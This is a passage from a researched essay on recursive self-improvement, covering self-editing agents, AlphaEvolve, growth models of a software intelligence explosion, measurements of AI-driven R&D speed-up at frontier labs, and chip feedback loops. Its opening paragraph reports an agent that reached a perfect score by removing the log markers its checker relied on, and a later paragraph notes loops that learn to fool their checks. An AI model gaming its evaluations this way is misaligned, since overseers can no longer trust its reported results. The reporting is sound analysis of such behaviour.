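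A smaller experiment produced a case of gaming much like Eurisko's. Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To fix this, the researchers ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring each agent with code that looked for special markers in its logs. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code. They found that such gaming was more common when the code was visible.

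### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parent agents, how it turned failures into proposed changes or how it scored the results. It could become better at improving itself only because it was tested on coding tasks and modifying itself was also a coding task. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would be no better at editing its own code.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, so it can still favor an agent whose own score is modest. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.

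*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) goes furthest towards making the improver itself editable. A single program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The underlying model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which earlier version to modify stay fixed. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the program improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also worked outside coding, where the original predecessor mostly failed. When the researchers customised the older system by hand for the new domains, the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant.

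One of the new tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The score rose from 0% to 71%, but this exaggerates the gain, because the starting agent scored zero only because it failed to answer in the required format. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. The second task was to write reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated robot's performance during training, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the meta agent fixed, the scores were 0% and 0.213, so making it editable helped on both tasks.

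The meta agents had also learned general ways to improve agents, and had built themselves a tracker for past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked. To test whether this helped elsewhere, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing any further. In 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents raised the original task agent's score from 0 to 0.62, while the original meta agent did not raise it at all. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far of a program improving its own ability to make improvements.

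The work did not show that such gains keep compounding. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with meta agents free to edit themselves again, programs that started with the transferred skills reached 0.64 and programs that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier learning gave them a head start but little or no lasting lead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. They attribute part of the limit to the fixed tasks and tests, and have tried letting the system edit how it chooses parents, with preliminary results.

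When a test can be edited, the easiest way to raise a score is often to make the test easier. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as letting evaluators evolve alongside the agents, but only in limited stages, to keep the standard from drifting.

A simpler alternative to scaffold editing is to let an unchanged agent think longer or try more often. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which both approaches had the same feedback and computing budget. Automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently perform better, and their benefits carried over only weakly to new tasks. Some of what looks like self-improvement may therefore come from using more computing power on each problem.

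### Reaching the model itself

A better scaffold can only bring out abilities that the model already has. Some systems change the model's weights. GENOME, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review, evolves small sets of weights attached to a model, and RISE trains a model to revise its own failed attempts. Both count as tuning within a fixed method. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no deployed system has convincingly met Yampolskiy's stricter standard for recursive self-improvement.

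Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve affected its own underlying models without editing itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it in *AlphaEvolve* as a system for discovering algorithms. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs and prompts language models to alter the better ones. The evaluator scores the new versions, the best join the population, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind (2025) used two of its Gemini models for this, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for more considered suggestions.

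AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a short and heavily used routine, in the code that trains Gemini. Google Cloud reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

AlphaEvolve has sped up the production of the models it runs on, which barely closes the loop that Good described. If every new model brought another 1% saving, it would take about 69 models to halve the training time. Speeding up this kernel alone could not achieve that. A 23% speed-up saved only 1% overall, so the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time, and even a kernel that ran instantly would save no more than that. The saving also makes the next model cheaper to train, but it doesn't make the model smarter unless Google uses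 the spare computing power for that purpose. Kernels and schedules suit AlphaEvolve because a computer can time them within minutes. A change that might make a model more intelligent is much harder to score, since somebody may have to train a model to test it.

### When improvement compounds

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang try to explain why some self-improvement loops build on their gains while others decay. They start from von Neumann's idea of a critical size for machines that build machines. Von Neumann concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs both the machinery that does the building and a tape that describes the whole machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that lasting self-improvement needs something similar, which they call introspection. The system must be able to obtain an adequate description of itself, simulate how it works, and target its changes accordingly. Below that threshold,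 improvement may stay partial, depend on outside help or turn into decline.

They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which guarantees that a program can obtain its own complete text and then carry out any computation on it. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and considers changes, and they prove it equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine. They judge that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that a model can comment on its own reasoning, but no evidence shows that it has full access to the machinery behind it.

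Models can get worse when they revise or learn from their own output, though the reason is less certain. In some experiments, models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often make correct answers worse. Training can fail in a similar way when each generation of models learns from text that earlier models produced. Rare patterns disappear and the output becomes less varied, which is known as model collapse. Even a small share of such text in the training data can cause it.

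None of this establishes that missing introspection is the cause. A quine has perfect access to its own code but never improves, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved a good deal even though the model inside it had no access to its own weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer the threshold as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have no measure of a language model's complexity. They also prove that no procedure can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement, so even a fully introspective system would have to test some of its changes or do without them.

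A simpler explanation for the same results is that the systems improved when they had a reliable outside check. The coding agents' changes were tested and AlphaEvolve's programs were timed, but the models that got worse had only their own judgments to go on. Such a check also limits what a loop can achieve, because the system gets better at whatever raises its score, including fooling the check.

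Self-improvement also depends on how capable the improver is. STOP, a program from 2024, uses a language model to improve other programs and then to improve itself, without changing the model's weights. *Dalek* reports that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The loop was the same in both cases, so the model's ability determined whether performance rose or fell.

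## Automated AI research: AI systems that build their successors

Most of the systems in the previous section improved the software around a language model without changing the model itself. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people to build better models. These people gather data, write training code, run experiments, repair failed training runs and decide what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems take over more and more of this work. They help produce a better model, and copies of that model then help build its successor.

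In an automated laboratory, AI systems can study a neural network from the outside, by training it in different ways and testing the results. So unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, the laboratory does not need a single program that understands itself.

### A workforce of AI researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this route. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate their own research. The paper concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress comes entirely from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It leaves hardware aside because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing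 and construction. Two of the co-authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had examined the same possibility in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models read and write. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would amount to 20 million working days of research every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's and that none is set aside for customers. The estimate also measures only hours of effort, which would be of little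 use until the systems could do research as well as experts.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguish three mechanisms by which such a workforce could improve its successors:

- **Code and designs.** AI systems write better training code, network architectures or chip layouts. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini is a small example.
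- **Data.** AI systems produce proofs, tools and worked solutions, and later models learn from them or look them up. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way, by training repeatedly on its own games while its basic design stayed the same.
- **Cooperation.** Agents divide the work and specialise. This frees resources for more agents, which can specialise further.

Genewein and colleagues compare these with human genes, culture and division of labour. Our genes change slowly, so recent generations became more capable than earlier ones mostly through culture and specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm his own food, even with access to every earlier physics text. The balance may be different for AI systems, because they can change their own designs quickly and because today's groups of agents are hardly specialised. The agents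 are mostly copies of one general model with different instructions, and the groups gain mainly from working in parallel.

### A model of the feedback loop

A growing workforce makes discoveries faster, but it also uses up the easy ones. Economists have long modelled this contest for technology as a whole, and Ord traces the equation that writers on AI now use to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

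dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%, because some of them do the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by 24% if the workforce stays the same size.

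As long as the researchers are human, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If C is fixed, only the last factor can change. In the example, doubling A doubles the workforce, which speeds up progress by 52%, but also makes ideas harder to find, which slows it by 24%. Progress is then about 15% faster overall, so the next doubling arrives sooner.

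Progress therefore accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues express this with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, growth in labour has the larger effect and the pace rises. The pace stays constant when r is 1 and falls when r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Chan's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

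The model also gives a timetable. Call the growth rate g. In the model g rises at a speed of (λ−β)g², which means that 1/g falls by the same amount every year. The pace is ten times its starting value when 1/g has lost nine-tenths of its own, and this takes

0.9 / ((λ−β) · g) years,

with g at its initial value. Genewein and colleagues conservatively put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, which corresponds to a g of 1.1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the tenfold speed-up then takes about 4.1 years. Chan and colleagues get about 1.5 years. The table shows how the inputs change the answer.

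| λ | β | r = λ/β | Growth at the start | Time to a tenfold pace | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | threefold a year | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | doubling every 4.5 months | 1.2 years | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | doubling every 4.5 months | 1.7 years | 3,700-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | doubling every 4.5 months | never | none |

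The second row uses Chan's inputs. Chan's estimate is 17 months, slightly more than the formula gives, because it takes 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, during which progress is already speeding up. About half of the time saved relative to the top row comes from faster initial growth, and about half from a wider gap between λ and β. The top row is much slower despite its higher r, so r shows whether progress accelerates but not how soon.

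The λ of 1.40 is oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas Ord limits λ to 1 on the grounds that people working at the same time duplicate effort. If λ drops to 1 and β stays the same, the explosion disappears, as in the bottom row. Keeping β fixed is probably too harsh, because fitting the same history with a lower λ would presumably give a lower β too. The third row keeps the ratio of λ to β at 1.39. The tenfold speed-up then takes about half a year longer and needs ten times as much room for improvement, and nobody knows how much room there is.

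"Tenfold" here refers to software alone. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI developers' effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If chips stopped improving and spending stopped rising, software would have to improve at 2.2 times its present rate to maintain the total growth rate. An explosion with fixed hardware would therefore begin with a slowdown, unless automation had already brought a large speed-up.

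The equation also omits generation time, which Ord showed to be decisive. In the top row, efficiency becomes infinite about five months after the pace reaches ten times its starting value, so the model must fail before then. Ord adds that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers can do more work but their ability stays the same. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make the next ones smarter.

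### What history suggests about r

Historical growth rates could provide an estimate of r. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of software both grow at steady rates, the model makes r equal to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if the number of researchers in some field doubles every 24 months and efficiency doubles every 16, r is 1.5. A workforce that doubled with every doubling of efficiency would then be more than large enough to sustain that rate of efficiency growth.

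Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for three subfields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The credible intervals, each of which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades after full automation.

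Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields if the boundary is too narrow and includes irrelevant ones if it is too wide. The bigger problem is that computing power was growing rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements give large gains only in big training runs. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gives relatively small gains in small runs. Such gains count as the researchers' work in these estimates, although they would have been smaller without the extra chips. This makes r look higher than it would be with hardware fixed, which is the case the model describes.

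Other omissions lower the estimate. Most studies look only at pretraining and ignore later training and better scaffolds. In the model, a cleverer researcher is also equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace an exceptional one. Another problem is that the existing estimates concern the cost of training a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two.

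I would not put much weight on a central estimate of 1.4 in either direction. Estimates above 1 are some evidence that diminishing returns alone would not stop the loop, but the bias from growing computing power could be enough to explain an estimate modestly above 1.

### Compute, data and time

Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. The other three, which the growth model leaves out, are limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes a long time no matter who does it.

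Compute, the processing power available to a laboratory, matters because AI research is largely experimental. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu examined it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

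More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. Its researchers then make training ten times as efficient. They can now repeat the old experiments with a tenth of the compute, but their largest run has also become equivalent to one ten times bigger. If experiments are informative only at a hundredth of that new size, the laboratory can still run only 100 a month. A million additional AI researchers could help choose which 100 to run, but they would use some of the compute themselves.

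Experiments may not have to grow like this. Researchers already use scaling laws, regular relations between a model's size and its performance, to predict how large models will perform from very small ones, and an AI workforce might get better at such predictions. It could also look for improvements that need little computing. But small experiments can miss effects that appear only at large scale, and those effects might become more important as models grow. Chan and colleagues conclude that more data are needed to settle the matter. The objection that experiments must grow seems to me the most serious one, because it does not depend on AI researchers having any particular weakness.

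Data is another constraint. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has instead come from models making many attempts at a problem and, after a computer checks which ones succeeded, learning from the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can often test whether a change makes training faster. It is less suited to biology, where someone has to carry out the experiments.

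The method needs something to check results against, and nobody has a fast, detailed measure of *general* intelligence that would still work above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Without such a measure, a laboratory's AI systems could get rapidly better at programming and mathematics while their other abilities improved slowly or went wrong unnoticed.

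Tasks that AI cannot do would matter more as it got faster at everything else. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast, however many AI researchers worked on it. Davidson and three other economists studied such bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). As Chan and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that automation could still set off an explosion if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. The calculation establishes what is possible in principle, but there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

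*2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports results from TasteVal, a benchmark designed to test research judgement, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing. Performance measured by experimental compute had recently been doubling about every three months, while the doubling time was 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Forecasts of when AI will match the best human researchers could therefore differ by years depending on the measure used.

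Finally, some steps take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a company would make two and a half years' worth of present progress during a three-month run, so the new model would be out of date before it was finished. Chan and colleagues mention that a laboratory can reduce this problem by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by training more efficiently so that a shorter run reaches the same level of ability. It is unclear how far either method can go.

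### How far the laboratories have got

AI now does a large part of the work, according to the companies' own figures. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Anthropic rated its research tasks by how much of each one its model Claude did. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Chan and colleagues describe this, a little generously, as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Naam, the software engineer whose Intel example appeared earlier, points out in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none entirely by itself. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

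The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. This is a large assumption because AI systems can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

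OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By August its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day, according to therandomarchivist. Naam finds much less independence in the same OpenAI report than the term "research intern" suggests. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long.

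On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but a twelvefold gap is still a reason for caution about Chan and colleagues' forecast, which they call tentative, that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The forecast extends the trend in METR's benchmark, and a real project includes many steps that no benchmark task has.

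None of these figures shows a self-sustaining loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which METR introduced in a note in July, defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Chan and colleagues draw on this work to conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached that threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam thinks the gap is wider and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects even fully autonomous research to face diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

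The best outside evidence came in November, after both assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, the results of unreleased models and interviews with employees. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

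METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. Most of this help still came from AI working as an assistant. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Writing code faster may also do little to speed up research if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

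The estimate of a twofold speed-up is fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

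Anthropic's earlier public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same August report. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the evidence than about whether it put the speedup above or below two. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

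OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, the first time it has given that rating to a model it released to the public. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the rating from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. In one of the tests, therandomarchivist reports, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43%, compared with 15% for Sol. Engineers had presumably already spent years tuning the code that trains Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's kernel cut its training time by only 1%, so a 43% saving on a small test model is unlikely to carry over to a frontier one.

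Google's leaders have been less specific. According to therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai reportedly told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. Neither remark, as reported, included a figure, and people who sell AI have reasons to tell investors such things even if the feedback loop is weak.

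Even if METR's factor of two is right, it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its models improved, so a twofold speed-up could have occurred with r above or below 1. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Only the companies have most of these figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report them.

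## Better chips and more factories

An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can grow only by using those chips better. AI could also increase the available computing power by designing better chips or building more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as two feedback loops, separate from each other and from the software loop.

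In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes TSMC's lithography machines. The same factories then produce chips that do more calculations per second. Developers use these chips to train better AI systems and run more copies of them, and those systems do the next round of chip research.

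In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories, known as fabs. The extra chips produce better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | 10¹² |
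| Chip technology | Refitting fabs and printing new chips: many months | about 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building new fabs: years | about 80% | 10⁵, or 10¹⁴ with all the sun's energy |

The last column shows how many times each loop could multiply effective compute, which is the amount of computing times the efficiency of the software. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The percentages assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that no regulation or conflict interferes. They come from a companion essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which explains them only qualitatively.

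Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own work as training data. Chip research would come next, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

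### A series that adds up to four years

Writers on AI have long discussed the chip technology loop. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) forecast a series of milestones, including self-improving AI. Ord points out that Solomonoff also wrote equations in which AI workers speed up Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do.

Round numbers make the idea easy to follow. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems that work at the same pace then take over all the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

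2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until the four-year mark is half what it was before, so the series ends in a singularity.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modeled this process continuously. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. A constant number of humans adds knowledge at a constant rate, which gives the ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then doubling their speed also doubles the percentage growth rate of that speed. Starting from a two-year doubling time, speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years. This is sooner than in the series above because the feedback is continuous.

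Moravec's later version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), lets the feedback be weaker:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

Here x can stand for computer speed, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite at time n. Setting n to 1 gives the 1999 model, where the singularity comes after 2.9 years. If n is 10, doubling x raises its growth rate by only 7%, and the singularity comes after about 29 years. Any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity, so the useful questions are how long it takes and what would interrupt the growth first.

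### Why real chips would not follow the series

The series holds only if every part of a doubling gets faster when computers do, and a faster computer does not make a fab's machines etch silicon any faster. Suppose that six months of each two-year doubling go on refitting fabs and printing chips, and that AI speeds up only the other eighteen. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on. Ten of them, a thousandfold gain, take eight years instead of the 20 they would take at the old pace, but there is no singularity, because no doubling can take less than six months.

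The delay depends on the kind of improvement. A fab can often start printing a new design within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues. A better lithography machine can't be used until ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it, and advances in basic materials science may take much longer to reach a factory. Even when a design goes straight into production, the new chips take time to replace or add to the existing stock. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A developer could shorten the wait by devoting a larger share of the new chips to its biggest training runs.

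New chip factories take longer and need a lot of capital. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. By then it planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories at the site. An AI system that found a way to double the world's chip output would still need someone to pay for the buildings and machines, probably years before they earned anything.

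Chip research also takes more and more effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips improved so much over those decades that the returns were still high. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in calculations per dollar. If that ratio also held for AI researchers who simply thought faster, Solomonoff's series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. With two doublings instead of five, it would take 6.8 years. Davidson and colleagues expect the ratio to be lower for thinking alone, because hardware research also uses laboratories and equipment, but still above one.

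That calculation depends on the researchers thinking faster. Recent chips have gained much of their power by doing more calculations in parallel, which helps a company run more AI researchers at once but does less to speed up each one. Extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so a doubling of computing power might shorten the time to the next doubling by much less than half. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this problem of duplicated work.

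Finally, chips have physical limits. Davidson and colleagues think the current kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, a limit the series would reach after six or seven doublings. They estimate that a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings, might be possible before chips reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further.

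### What AI has done for chip design

AI already helps with particular steps in designing chips, though the best-known result is disputed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place large blocks of circuitry on a chip. This job took engineers months, but the researchers reported that the system produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours. Google has used it on its own AI chips.

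Researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's AlphaChip method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), after rebuilding parts of it that Google had not released. They found that an older search technique and a commercial design tool usually matched or beat it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the researchers had left out AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. That is a fair objection to the test, but it does not show that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, so the layouts worked. To measure how much they helped, outsiders would need to run the best competing tools on the same designs, which are proprietary.

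AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, also simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip. Its developers acknowledged that the ordinary design software used later in the process had independently found the same simplification.

These tools shorten the part of the cycle that was already relatively short. Google's engineers designed, built and installed the company's first AI chip in 15 months, which they considered quick. Saving a few months of layout work on such a project would be valuable, but it would not change how long TSMC takes to build a fab. People still do most of the work, as in Intel's loop.

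### How the loops reinforce one another

A weak software loop might still contribute to an explosion if better chips compensated for its weakness. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of the whole economy. Its sectors include software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. In the research sectors, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but an advance in one sector makes research in others more productive. AI does a share of the tasks in each sector, and higher output pays for more research and more computing power.

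The model therefore has two kinds of feedback, one technological and one economic. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when the two together outweigh diminishing returns.

A two-sector example shows how this can happen when neither loop is strong enough by itself. Suppose AI does all software research, and each doubling of the AI workforce leads to 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would gradually slow. Now suppose that AI also does 5% of hardware research, and that doubling all the effort in that field brings five doublings in chip performance. Doubling the AI workforce then brings 5% of five, or 0.25 of a doubling, in chip performance. Better software and better chips both enlarge the workforce, so the total is 1.05 doublings for each doubling put in, which is just enough for progress to accelerate.

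Hardware matters so much in this example because its historical returns are high. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, while 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. In another simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

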